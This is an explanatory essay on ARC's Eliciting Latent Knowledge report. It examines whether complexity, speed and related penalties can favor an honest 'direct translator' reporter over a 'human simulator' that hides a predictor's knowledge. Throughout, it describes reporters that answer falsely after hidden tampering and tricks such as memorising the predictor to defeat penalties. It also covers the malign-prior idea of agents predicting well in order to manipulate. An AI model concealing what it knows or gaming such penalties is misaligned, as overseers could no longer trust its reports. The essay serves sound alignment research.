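# Simplicity and speed penalties in ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

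## Two reporters that fit the training data equally well

A trained model may rely on facts about the world that never appear in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem of how to train the model to report those facts when people can check its answers only in easy cases. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group that Christiano founded.

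A reporter can give good answers in the easy cases either by answering honestly or by repeating what a person would think. The two methods give different answers only where nobody can check. One proposed remedy is to penalize complex or slow models during training, in the hope that the honest method is simpler or faster. Judging such a penalty requires knowing exactly what the two methods are and what each needs to run.

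### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has more sensors and actuators than its owner can operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core component is the *predictor*, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions, given the footage so far. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor. A second model, trained on human judgments, rates the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video is rated highest.

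Some sequences produce a video of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. The video is the same in both cases, so the ratings are too. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC does not want to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them.

The predictor, however, must represent the difference somewhere, because it could not forecast what a tampered camera shows without taking the tampering into account. Facts that the predictor uses in its forecasts but that are not visible in the video are its *latent knowledge*. ARC therefore adds a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" An honest "no" would let people reject a plan without understanding how the theft worked.

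### One theft, two answers

To describe what a reporter might do, ARC assumes that the predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The person who labels the training answers thinks with a different Bayes net. The predictor's variables might record the voltage on a wire or the contents of a point in space, while the person has a variable for where the diamond is. Both use *inference*, which means working out the probable values of unseen variables from those observed.

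Suppose a thief puts up a screen that shows the camera an undisturbed room, then takes the diamond. The predictor fixes the variables for the opening footage and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the remaining video. Its inferred values include the screen and the missing diamond, but the predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal. Someone then asks whether the diamond is in the room.

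The *direct translator*, the reporter ARC wants, starts from the inferred values and uses a function to compute each human variable from the predictor's variables. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks whether the person would class that spot as inside the vault, in the robber's pack, or out of the country. It finds the diamond in the pack, sets the person's variable to match, and answers "no". *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement that accompanied the report, describes learning this map between the AI's model of the world and the human one as the core difficulty.

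The *human simulator* runs the inference a person would make from the opening footage, the actions and the predicted video. It ignores almost everything else the predictor has inferred. Someone watching this footage would see a diamond where it belongs, so the reporter answers "yes".

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
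| A theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a false picture | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference between the reporters with two worlds that produce identical videos. The human simulator must give the same answers in both because it uses only the video, while the direct translator gives different answers.

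### Why the labels leave a tie

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask only questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering it attempts is obvious. The training set then contains cases like those in the table's top two rows. If every label is right, both reporters match every label and have the same *loss*, the measure of error on the training data. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to lower the loss, so nothing in the data steers it toward one reporter over the other. Christiano and colleagues object that nothing rules out it finding the human simulator, though they do not predict that it would.

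Mistaken labels break the tie in favor of the human simulator. When a person mislabels a case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores well, while the direct translator gives the true answer and is penalized. If training needs 10,000 examples, the error rate must stay well below one in 10,000. ARC suggests some defenses, such as penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, or rechecking the few examples that affect the reporter most. But it mostly sets the issue aside, arguing that a method that favors the direct translator under perfect labels would also work with some small rate of error.

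Better labels do not fix the method in the worst case either. ARC first imagines a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the result knowing what they did. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. A reporter that simulates an observer who considers only a few of the others now has a higher loss, because that observer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred avoids this loss but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could widen human understanding, for instance through debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed person the computing budget can produce, but the predictor may have learned things that no explanation within that budget could teach that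 person. Finally, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond", which would leave them unable to label anything beyond the footage.

So ARC turns from the data to the reporter's internals. It adds a *regularizer*, a term in the training loss that disfavors models with some property:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

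Here λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts; ARC's sample code uses 0.1. Write Q for a reporter's question-answering loss and R for its penalty, with T for the direct translator and S for the human simulator. The direct translator has the lower total when

Q(T) + λR(T) < Q(S) + λR(S)

With error-free labels, Q(T) equals Q(S), so the condition reduces to R(T) < R(S). The penalty alone then determines which of the two has the lower total, whatever the size of λ, though a very large λ would favor some third reporter that answers badly but has almost no penalty. If label errors give the human simulator an advantage of e in question-answering loss, the direct translator has the lower total only if λ(R(S) − R(T)) exceeds e. A penalty that only narrowly favors the direct translator would therefore be of little use with real labels.

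### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests each idea in a game between two roles, which a single researcher can play alone. A round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker picks a test case, which specifies how the predictor works and how the person reasons. In the SmartVault they use different Bayes nets.
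3. The builder names the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker names a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder may dispute the scenario by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction, or may argue that the strategy would find the desired reporter after all.

If the builder's defense holds, the breaker needs a new test case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

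The breaker wins by finding a *counterexample*, a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the strategy would select a reporter that conceals what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues require that the model understand the question, that its answer be plainly wrong about something concrete, with no borderline cases about what counts as a diamond, and that the model know the answer is wrong. They have no formal definition of "know", so they look for clear cases, such as a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of a theft while its reporter answers that there was no theft.

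ARC demands success in every possible case because it worries that a method which works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Working this way is also practical, since a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. No real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but Christiano argues in *My research methodology* (2021) that capable models will probably do some reasoning of this simple sort among much else, and that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. This is a fair defense of using simple cases to filter out strategies, but neither the argument nor a counterexample in this game shows how often a strategy would fail in practice.

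### Universal priors and speed priors

Arguments about which of two models is "simpler" have an idealized version in the theory of prediction. A *simplicity prior* is a preference among models that gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The *universal prior*, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, applies this to every possible computer program. The prior probability of a string of symbols x is

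M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that print x

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), gives a small example: after seeing 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011) and rescales the two so that they add up to one, which gives the probabilities for the next bit. In a common variant, which *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* sets against the sum over programs, only the shortest encoding of each hypothesis counts.

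Running time plays no part in the formula, so a program that takes longer than the age of the universe loses nothing by it. A *speed prior* is any preference that also discounts programs for the computation they use. One simple form divides by the number of steps t(p):

weight of p = 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p)

The negative base-2 logarithm of a program's weight under either prior can serve as the penalty R. It equals ℓ(p) for the universal prior and ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) for this speed prior.

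The universal prior and the speed prior can disagree. Suppose one program is 100 bits long and runs for a trillion steps, and another is 120 bits long and runs for a thousand. The universal prior favors the shorter program by a factor of 2^20, about a million. The speed prior also penalizes running time, and the longer program takes a billionth as many steps, so the speed prior favors it by roughly 950 to 1.

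### How reasoning from priors reached ARC's method

Well before the ELK report, Christiano argued that the universal prior includes short programs that simulate whole universes, that agents with their own goals could arise in those universes, and that such agents might predict our data accurately for a time in order to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Xu, later a co-author of the ELK report, credits Christiano with the argument and expands it. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a July 2018 attempt to clarify it. The argument is still disputed. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth came to take it more seriously but kept many reservations.

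Apart from the other universes, the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* has much the same structure as ARC's. Xu asks how the universal prior would predict what a person types next. One program simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. Another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the entire universe from its beginning and locates the typing within it. All three could predict the same keystrokes, and the third may be the shortest, because the universe began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. Xu also imagines a version of Python in which a programmer must type most characters ten times. The shortest way to write nearly any program in it is to call ordinary Python with a single command, which bypasses any safety features of the new language. A preference for short programs can thus select one that reproduces the data in a way nobody intended.

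Xu considers the objection that a program that behaves well and later turns bad must be longer than one that stays good, because it has to store the switch. Xu replies that no switch is necessary, because the simulated agents work out the strategy for themselves. The same objection applies to the reporters, but the human simulator needs no switch either, because the same unchanging procedure gives true answers in easy cases and a false one after a hidden theft. This comparison is an inference and appears in neither text.

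*My research methodology* (2021) describes how Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm that might work and telling a story about how it fails. The ELK report describes this in a footnote as essentially the same method it uses. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI models the world as atoms and reads its video data directly off the simulation. Adding statements about how atoms make up familiar objects would lower the model's prior probability without improving any prediction, so nothing in the search favors keeping the facts that people need. Christiano then challenges the story, much as a builder would, and finds that it is contradictory because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. This objection does not rule out a less extreme version, in which the AI's concepts are simpler than ours or merely alien.

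The same year, Christiano wrote a series of posts about models that learn to predict human answers instead of answering honestly. One post compares the complexity of a map between the AI's concepts and the person's with the complexity of the person's own model, and ARC's complexity penalty is based on this comparison. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano, lists problems with one of the proposals and patches some of them. Xu's *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* records a week's work with Christiano on the mismatch between world models. According to a note at the top, ARC's report has made it obsolete. The report's appendix includes a worked Game of Life model.

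There is less evidence that the universal prior itself influenced the ELK report, which never mentions it or Solomonoff by name. But two of the report's three authors had written about the universal prior, and Christiano had already treated neural networks as a practical counterpart of it, with some of the same dangers. It is reasonable to infer that they carried over the habit of asking which program is shorter. The adversarial side of the method has a separate and better-documented origin. Christiano likens it to the worst-case analysis of algorithms and to early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had formal definitions of security.

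ARC's setting also differs from the idealization in ways that affect every penalty. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) lists two well-known problems with the universal prior: no computer can calculate it, and program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, in effect the programming language. A change of language could therefore reverse a narrow ranking of two reporters. One standard response is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but this helps little here because more easy cases never separate two reporters that agree on all of them. Gradient descent also doesn't sum over programs. It adjusts one network of fixed design and may never reach the reporter with the lowest total loss. ARC's sample code replaces program length with the sum of the squared parameters, which is easy to compute but only loosely related to the number of bits in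 a program.

ARC also wants a solution that requires only slightly more computation than training the predictor without a reporter, whereas the universal prior places no limit on running time. ARC does not commit to one measure of simplicity. Besides penalties on complexity and computation time, Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing reporters that rely on what the predictor computes last, reporters that would work equally well with many different predictors, and reporters whose answers are inconsistent across inputs.

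## Penalizing the reporter's complexity

A complexity penalty compares the lengths of two descriptions, so its effect depends heavily on what the human simulator's description has to include. If the predictor already contains a model of people that the simulator can use, the description needs only a short instruction for finding that model. Otherwise, the description has to include such a model. Christiano analyzed the first case earlier in 2021, and the ELK report then moved to the second.

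### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano's example is a single network with a world model and an output stage, or head, that answers questions. The world model takes N bits to specify, where N is about a trillion. An honest head, which does the direct translator's job, takes another 10,000 bits because it needs rules for turning the model's internal variables into natural language. A head that predicts human answers takes only 1,000 bits. The world model already predicts human behavior, including what people will write when asked a question, so this head only has to find that prediction and output it.

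honest answers: N + 10,000 bits

predicted human answers: N + 1,000 bits

The world model doesn't affect the comparison because both versions contain it. Under the universal prior, the remaining 9,000-bit difference gives the wrong model 2^9,000 times the weight of the right one.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* points out that the gap may not be real, because a world model that includes people must contain a lot of information about their language, which the honest head might be able to reuse. The post still treats the gap as real because this reuse could fail. If the model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no convenient place to read off what their words mean. If it represents their use of language along with their biases, an honest head that copied from it would copy the mistakes too.

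Christiano's repair relies on the honest model describing language twice, once in the head and once in the simulated people. It learns the model in two stages. The first stage uses N/2 + 11,000 bits to specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, but keeps only versions in which the two heads agree on the training set.

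Without the agreement condition, the second stage would cost N/2 bits and the total would be N + 11,000, which is worse than either original model. The condition saves bits because it rules out almost every way of filling in the people. Most conceivable people would use words in ways that do not match the honest head. If only one in 2^10,000 uses them correctly, then requiring agreement supplies 10,000 bits that the second stage no longer has to specify:

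(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

The reduction in complexity equals the complexity of the honest head only if a randomly chosen model of people is as unlikely to get language right as a randomly chosen head. If random models of people get language right more often than that, agreement is less surprising and the reduction is smaller. An ordinary simplicity prior could in principle find the same compression, but the resulting model would have to solve a hard search problem every time it ran. Learning in two stages does the search during training instead.

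Even if everything works, the honest model only ties with the model that predicts the labels, at N + 1,000 bits each. To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding examples in which a more careful labeling process, with help from AI, catches errors in the ordinary one. A head that predicts the ordinary labels gets these examples wrong. A head that predicts the careful labels might take 2,000 bits, which would bring the total to N + 2,000 and make the honest model simpler by 1,000 bits. Christiano described the assumptions behind this last step as somewhat heroic.

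The agreement condition requires someone to specify which parts of the model belong to which stage, and *Answering questions honestly* finds no satisfactory way to keep that specification simple. A bad model can also use the second head to test whether the world model predicts one half of each training example from the other half, rather than whether two answers agree. The prediction condition determines most of the world model, including the people in it, so adding the agreement condition saves little more complexity.

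The post tries to fix this by requiring agreement on every possible input instead of only on the training set. But people can't answer every question correctly, so the condition has to exempt questions that the simulated person would not understand. The simplest person who satisfies the condition then understands nothing, because every question is exempt. The condition no longer forces the model to contain people who use language correctly, so the saving disappears. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to that version.

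### A simulator with its own model of people

In the ELK report, the human simulator learns its own model of people instead of borrowing the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing seems almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together, and that it was the main example in Christiano's earlier work. They set it aside because preventing it would not solve the problem. A reporter without access to the predictor's model of people could still learn one from scratch, and that could still be simpler than translating. A method that prevents this would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and it would probably deal with borrowing as well. The report's counterexample is also more general than the earlier one, since it applies even to a predictor that has no model of people.

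With this change, the simulator starts out more complex than the direct translator, whereas in the 2021 arithmetic it started out simpler. Its description now has to include everything the person believes about how the world works, a procedure for inference, and a way to extract the video from the predictor's state. The direct translator has to specify only how each human concept corresponds to the predictor's variables. It does not need the relationships among those concepts, because the predictor has already worked out what happens. This is ARC's case for a complexity penalty, but it applies only if the training setup keeps the reporter from borrowing from the predictor. Otherwise, the simulator may need little more than a pointer, and the penalty could favor it from the start.

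ARC also considers training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. As an invented example of how much this might help, suppose the human model takes a million bits and contains 10,000 concepts, each of which takes 50 bits to locate in the predictor. A translator for all of them takes 500,000 bits, half as many as the simulator. If the diamond question involves only three concepts, its translator takes 150 bits, while a simulator that needs the whole human model still takes a million.

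That assumes that a person's belief about the diamond draws on nearly everything they know. A simulator built for one question could presumably leave out anything irrelevant to it, which would narrow the margin. Still, one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because ARC could then train a general reporter that has to agree with it.

### How the translator could become longer

The counterexample is a predictor with a very large Bayes net. The simulator's length depends only on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's variables, and those connections may become longer. In the invented example, the general translator loses its advantage once each concept takes more than 100 bits to locate. The translator for the diamond question keeps its advantage up to about 333,000 bits per concept, so splitting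 up the questions raises the threshold but doesn't remove it.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the growth with the question of how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator must identify which arrangements of bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator must also identify which molecules make up a body. A predictor that represents atoms adds another layer, and one that represents fields adds one more. The simulator doesn't get longer, because the person who answers the question has learned nothing new.

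ARC admits that the example is not very realistic and cannot continue indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. The translator's length also need not grow quickly in this example, because if it can pass through the layers in order, each one adds only the length of a single map. In a footnote, ARC says that a deep mismatch in physics is unlikely and that suitable regularization might pick out the right translation relatively easily. It worries more about predictors whose concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones, for instance because they mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world. Existing neural networks look complicated enough internally that translating them may already take a long description.

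The argument's weakest step is the claim that there is "no obvious upper bound" on the translator's complexity. Failing to see a limit does not show that translators grow without one. But the counterexample does not need unlimited growth. The human model has a fixed length, and under ARC's rules, one possible predictor whose translator is longer than the simulator is enough to defeat the penalty. To rescue the penalty, someone would need to show that the translator is always shorter than the simulator.

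In the forum discussion of the report, one reader objected that the simulator might grow too, because it has to imitate the best-informed person that AI assistants can produce within the computing budget. A larger predictor comes with a larger budget, so that person would know more and the simulator would need a longer description.

Christiano agreed that something like this could happen, but gave two reasons for expecting more from computation time than from complexity. First, training could plausibly include problems that take ever more computation, whereas there may be a fixed limit to how complex a theory people can reach by doing science. Second, the assistants would probably share their parameters with the predictor, since training many separate ones would be expensive, so they would add little complexity that the predictor did not already contain. Christiano did not hold either view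 strongly. The second reason also depends on the borrowing that ARC had set aside, because shared parameters limit the simulator's growth only if the simulator can draw on what the predictor and the assistants have in common.

Another reader objected that ELK would be intractable if translation could be arbitrarily complex. Christiano replied that the translator can grow without limit as the predictor grows, but that it isn't clear it can become arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. For example, it might always have 0.1 percent of the predictor's complexity. He was talking about computation, and offered this as a hope. If a predictor "knows" only what it uses to lower its loss, the translator might be no more complex than the part of the predictor that does this, plus some amount that depends on the human model.

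A similar limit on description length would make honest reporters practical to train, but it would not fix the complexity penalty. 0.1 percent of a trillion-bit predictor is a billion bits, a thousand times the length of the human model in the invented example. The limit also may not hold for description length. Christiano and colleagues say that the worst cases for ELK are those where identifying human concepts is more complex than the original predictor.

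### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

Another of ARC's proposals uses the fact that the translator works only with the predictor it translates. To find out whether there is a diamond, the translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If those nodes represented something else, the answer would be gibberish. The human simulator reads only the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. ARC therefore adds a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with.

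The reason for counting predictors is that a long translator may not be wasteful. Someone who knows the human model and how it maps onto the predictor knows a lot about the predictor. The translator's bits can therefore both define the reporter and help describe the predictor, so the translator and predictor together might take fewer bits than the simulator and predictor. Christiano's two-stage scheme had a similar aim, but it used the honest head to shorten the description of people.

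Nobody can count all the compatible predictors, so the algorithm searches for the simplest one instead:

1. It starts from the real predictor and looks for an alternative that is as simple as possible but still gives plausible answers when paired with the reporter.
2. It measures how much simpler the alternative is than the real predictor.
3. It adds this difference to the reporter's own complexity to get the penalty.

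"Plausible" has to include the probabilities of events given other events. Otherwise the search would settle on a predictor that assigns probability 1 to nothing interesting ever happening, because that predictor is simple and easy to reconcile with almost any reporter.

A bad reporter can get around the penalty by storing a copy of the predictor. Before answering each question, it checks a random part of the predictor against the copy. If they match, it simulates a person, and if not, it outputs nonsense. This reporter works with exactly one predictor and does very little extra computation. Only the stored copy adds substantially to its complexity, and the copy is long if the predictor is complicated. But a predictor can have an enormous Bayes net and still have a short description if it applies the same few laws to every atom, as in the report's Game of Life model. The stored copy may then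 be shorter than the translator.

ARC notes that a predictor of the real world also has to specify the world's starting conditions, including the people in it, and that these can't be described briefly. ARC doubts that this helps the translator, since both reporters fully determine how people answer questions and so compress that part of the predictor equally well. The rest of the predictor would still have to make up for the translator's extra length. ARC adds in a footnote that the matter is not completely settled.

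There is also a much simpler way to cheat, which the report does not mention. The search in step 1 looks only for the simplest compatible predictor, so the reporter doesn't need to recognize the real one. It can store the real predictor's size and output nonsense whenever it is paired with a smaller predictor. The simplest compatible predictor is then exactly as large as the real one, and the difference in step 2 is zero. Storing the size of a trillion-bit predictor takes only about 40 bits, whereas the number of bits needed for memorization rises with the predictor's complexity.

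### The circuit distillation prior

In March 2022 Evan Hubinger and Kate Woolverton proposed a version that blocks the size check. Their *circuit distillation prior* measures complexity by the number of logic gates in a Boolean circuit, written c. It considers only reporters that answer the training questions correctly and give consistent answers, and weights each reporter f as follows:

weight of f = 2^(−c(f)) × P(M′ = M, given that f answers correctly when it reads M′)

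M is the real predictor, and M′ is a predictor drawn at random, with smaller circuits more likely. The second factor is the probability that M′ is M, given that the reporter does not fail on M′. This probability is higher for a reporter that depends on many details of M, because few other predictors would work with it.

Taking the negative logarithm gives an approximate cost:

cost of f ≈ c(f) + c(M) − c(smallest M′ that works with f)

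The direct translator T does almost none of the work of finding answers, so it should need the whole predictor, and the last two terms cancel. The human simulator S in this analysis does borrow from the predictor, but only its model of people, H. The smallest predictor that works with S is therefore H alone. The translator has the lower cost when

c(T) − c(M) < c(S) − c(H)

which rearranges to

c(T) < c(S) + c(M−H)

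where M−H is the part of the predictor that does not model people. A plain circuit-size penalty requires c(T) < c(S). If the simulator has 20 million gates, the model of people 10 million and the whole predictor 100 million, the translator can now have up to 110 million gates instead of 20 million. A simulator that contained its own model of people would do worse than one that borrowed, because it would be larger and would also depend on less of the predictor.

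The size check fails because about 2^c(M) different circuits have c(M) gates. A randomly drawn M′ of that size is very unlikely to be the real predictor, so the reporter gains nothing. The approximate penalty above leaves this out because it is based only on the smallest predictor that works. Anyone who used it in training would have to pad smaller predictors with random gates so that their size revealed nothing.

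Memorization also fails. Each gate of the predictor that the reporter checks adds one gate to the smallest predictor that works, but it also adds one to the reporter, so the two effects cancel and the overhead of checking is a net loss. A bad reporter could gain only by using a test that recognizes the predictor with far fewer gates than the predictor contains. The test would have to identify the whole circuit by examining a small part of it. Hubinger and Woolverton think this would be very hard but can't rule it out. If it is possible, the translator's allowance shrinks from c(M−H) to the size of the test.

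The prior still fails when the translator is larger than the simulator and the non-human part of the predictor combined. With the numbers above, it would fail if the translator had 150 million gates. Failure is less likely when the predictor applies simple laws to many atoms. Such a predictor is short as a program but large as a circuit, because a circuit needs separate gates for each application of a law. But the translator's circuit may grow as well, and Hubinger and Woolverton do not try to show that it grows more slowly. They also leave open how to turn the prior into a training method.

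Christiano and colleagues also suggest shortening the translator when the predictor is simple compared with it. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, the reporter need not specify which configurations of quarks are diamonds. It could include a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, and training could find a function of the predictor's variables that fits them. A few facts might identify diamonds uniquely, and everything else a person knows about diamonds would then serve as a check. But the search must not return "whatever a person would call a diamond", which fits the same facts. ARC would need a simple way to describe a family of functions that excludes the human simulator, and it does not know whether one exists.

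## Penalizing the reporter's computation time

A direct translator with a long description might still be quick to run, so ARC also considers penalizing computation time. The human simulator has to run inference over the whole human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed.

Christiano and colleagues suggest either capping the reporter's running time or adding it to the loss. Their sample code uses a clock, but in practice they would calculate the time from the network's design, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. The penalty has no effect unless the parameters influence how long the reporter runs. A standard network does the same amount of computation on every input, so the reporter would need some way to stop early.

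### Reusing the predictor's inferences

This penalty also seems to fail when the predictor is large enough. ARC imagines a predictor with 10^13 nodes, where almost any question might require the translator to look at a great many of them. Even a trivial operation on each would add up. If the simulator's running time depended only on the size of the human model, the simulator would be faster than the translator for every predictor above a certain size.

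But the simulator's running time may also grow. To match the labels of the operator who exploits one of a hundred software flaws, the simulator has to work out from the video and the actions which flaw the operator used. The predictor has already worked this out to forecast the video, so the translator can read off the result. A better predictor solves harder inference problems, so the work the translator avoids may grow along with the network it has to read.

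The counterexample is a training set whose questions need only easy inference. If the simulator could do exact inference in the human model, its running time would again be fixed, and a large predictor would make the translator slower than the simulator. ARC considers exact inference implausible in general because the world contains problems that would take exponentially long to solve. For example, someone in the vault could type a message and encrypt it, and nobody who saw only the encrypted text could recover the original.

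Such a question does not help the translator, though, because the predictor can't break the encryption either, so both reporters fail. A useful question must be one that the predictor has already solved, that someone can label correctly, and that the simulator can answer only with a lot of computation. The range of such questions may be narrow, since the simulator sees the predicted video and can easily answer a question if the video contains a clear trace of the answer. Translation also has to save more time than any other available shortcut, or training may find that shortcut instead.

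ARC still found "much more hope" here than in its earlier counterexamples, probably because this one depends on the training questions, which the developers choose, whereas the complexity counterexample depends on what the predictor turns out to be like. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's early 2022 contest announcement, told entrants to assume that no human questioner could think of questions that force the simulator into hard inference. It left open whether the algorithm's designer might find a trick for generating them. ARC would also accept a fastest reporter that was not honest but used direct translation as one of its tools, because training would then have had to discover the translator, which ARC regards as the hardest part.

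A reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked whether reusing the predictor's work should lower the translator's complexity as well as its running time. Reuse does shorten the translator's description somewhat, but making the inference harder doesn't increase that saving much, because the simulator can run the same short procedure for longer. This adds many steps to its computation but hardly lengthens its description.

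### Both costs in the Game of Life

An appendix to ARC's report compares the reporters in Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough to write out as code. It consists of a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

The predictor has learned these rules. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the counts with seven kinds of object. For instance, one kind has five cells and moves diagonally, and another has four cells and stays still. Two catch-all kinds, "active" and "stable", cover whatever people can't identify.

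Every question is about how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The translator stores each object's exact pattern of cells. It goes through the grid histories to which the predictor assigns some probability and adds up the probabilities of those with the pattern in the right place. The simulator reduces each history to cell counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier draft of the example, describes a churning region that regulates its own cell counts so that it looks like a solid wall. The simulator reports that the wall is intact, while the translator would give a different answer.

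If an object consists of n cells, the translator has to store n cells and compare n cells, so its description and its running time both grow in proportion to n. The simulator stores rules for how objects behave and checks them against the counts. The appendix takes both of its costs to grow more slowly than n. As an invented illustration, suppose the translator costs n and the simulator costs 5,000 + 50√n:

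| Cells in the object (n) | Translator's cost | Simulator's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 55,000 |

Above 10,000 cells, a penalty on this cost favors the simulator.

The appendix assumes the slower growth without deriving it. For description length, it states that the rules of behavior grow more slowly than the objects. For running time, it assumes that people in a world of larger objects would see correspondingly coarser counts. It also assumes that extracting the counts takes little computation, but counting the live cells in a block requires reading every cell in it. The computation is small only if the simulator can take the counts from the predictor, which has to produce them anyway. The appendix also ignores how many histories of objects the simulator has to consider, a number that would be large if inference were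 hard.

The translator might also have shortcuts. For example, an object with repeating parts has a short description, and the translator might be able to recognize it from a sample of its cells. ARC concludes only that the translator could be longer and slower.

### Charging for the predictor's later stages

The predictor computes its variables in some order, and the video comes last. The simulator can't start without the video, whereas the translator may need only facts that the predictor computed earlier. ARC therefore proposes penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself without penalty.

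Suppose a fake screen hides a theft but rips after the robber has left. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the end of the video to determine whether a person would notice anything.

This penalty rewards stopping early, and a bad reporter can stop earlier than an honest one. An honest reporter reports that the diamond is safe once it finds a convincing argument that the diamond will stay in the room, whereas a bad reporter needs only a convincing argument that either the diamond will stay or a person will believe it has stayed. ARC's counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and who will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. When the robber tampers with the camera, it is not yet settled whether the theft will happen, but it is already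 clear that nobody will believe the diamond is gone, so the bad reporter stops and reports that it is safe.

Training selects this reporter only if the shortcut saves time on the training set. It could if the set included robbers who tampered with the camera and then failed, because "safe" would be the right answer and this reporter would reach it sooner. One reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* objected that the counterexample therefore needs tampering in the training data. The reader preferred one that works without it, since alignment would be much easier if it required only clean training data.

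Contest entrants proposed several variants, which Alignment Research Center sorted by how the reporter gets its variables:

- If the reporter chooses them and pays for each one, the robber case returns in a slightly different form. Fewer variables may be enough to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true.
- If the designers fix a small set for each question, an honest reporter may not find what it needs. A predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in an internal language, and the position of a given fact could depend on the order in which the predictor noticed things.
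- If each of many reporters gets a random subset, the hope is that some subsets are enough for translation but not for simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer variables, because almost any subset that is enough for the translator is then enough for the simulator as well.

The bad reporter in the robber case still looks for honest reasons to stop, so it must contain something like the translator. ARC hoped to extract that part by having people, with AI help, search for the translator and the shortcuts separately, then discard the shortcuts. ARC put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this at below 50 percent.

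### Checking answers across inputs

The simulator handles each input separately and gives whatever answer would convince a person about that input. ARC next proposes comparing its answers across many inputs. Two plans might be nearly identical, with tampering obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that plan may be describing what people can see.

ARC also gives a numerical example. The vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some plans repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor accounts for the fact that this can corrupt the camera, so it assigns these plans a 49 percent chance of tampering. People notice the memory accesses but don't know what they do, so they still expect tampering 1 percent of the time.

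For these plans, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person who sees one of those videos thinks that tampering and a successful defense are equally likely, so the simulator gives each about a 25 percent chance overall. It almost never reports both, since either one explains the video, whereas independent events with those chances would coincide about 6 percent of the time. The translator reports tampering 49 percent of the time and a successful defense 1 percent of the time, and the two reports are uncorrelated. A penalty on negative correlation would therefore favor the translator.

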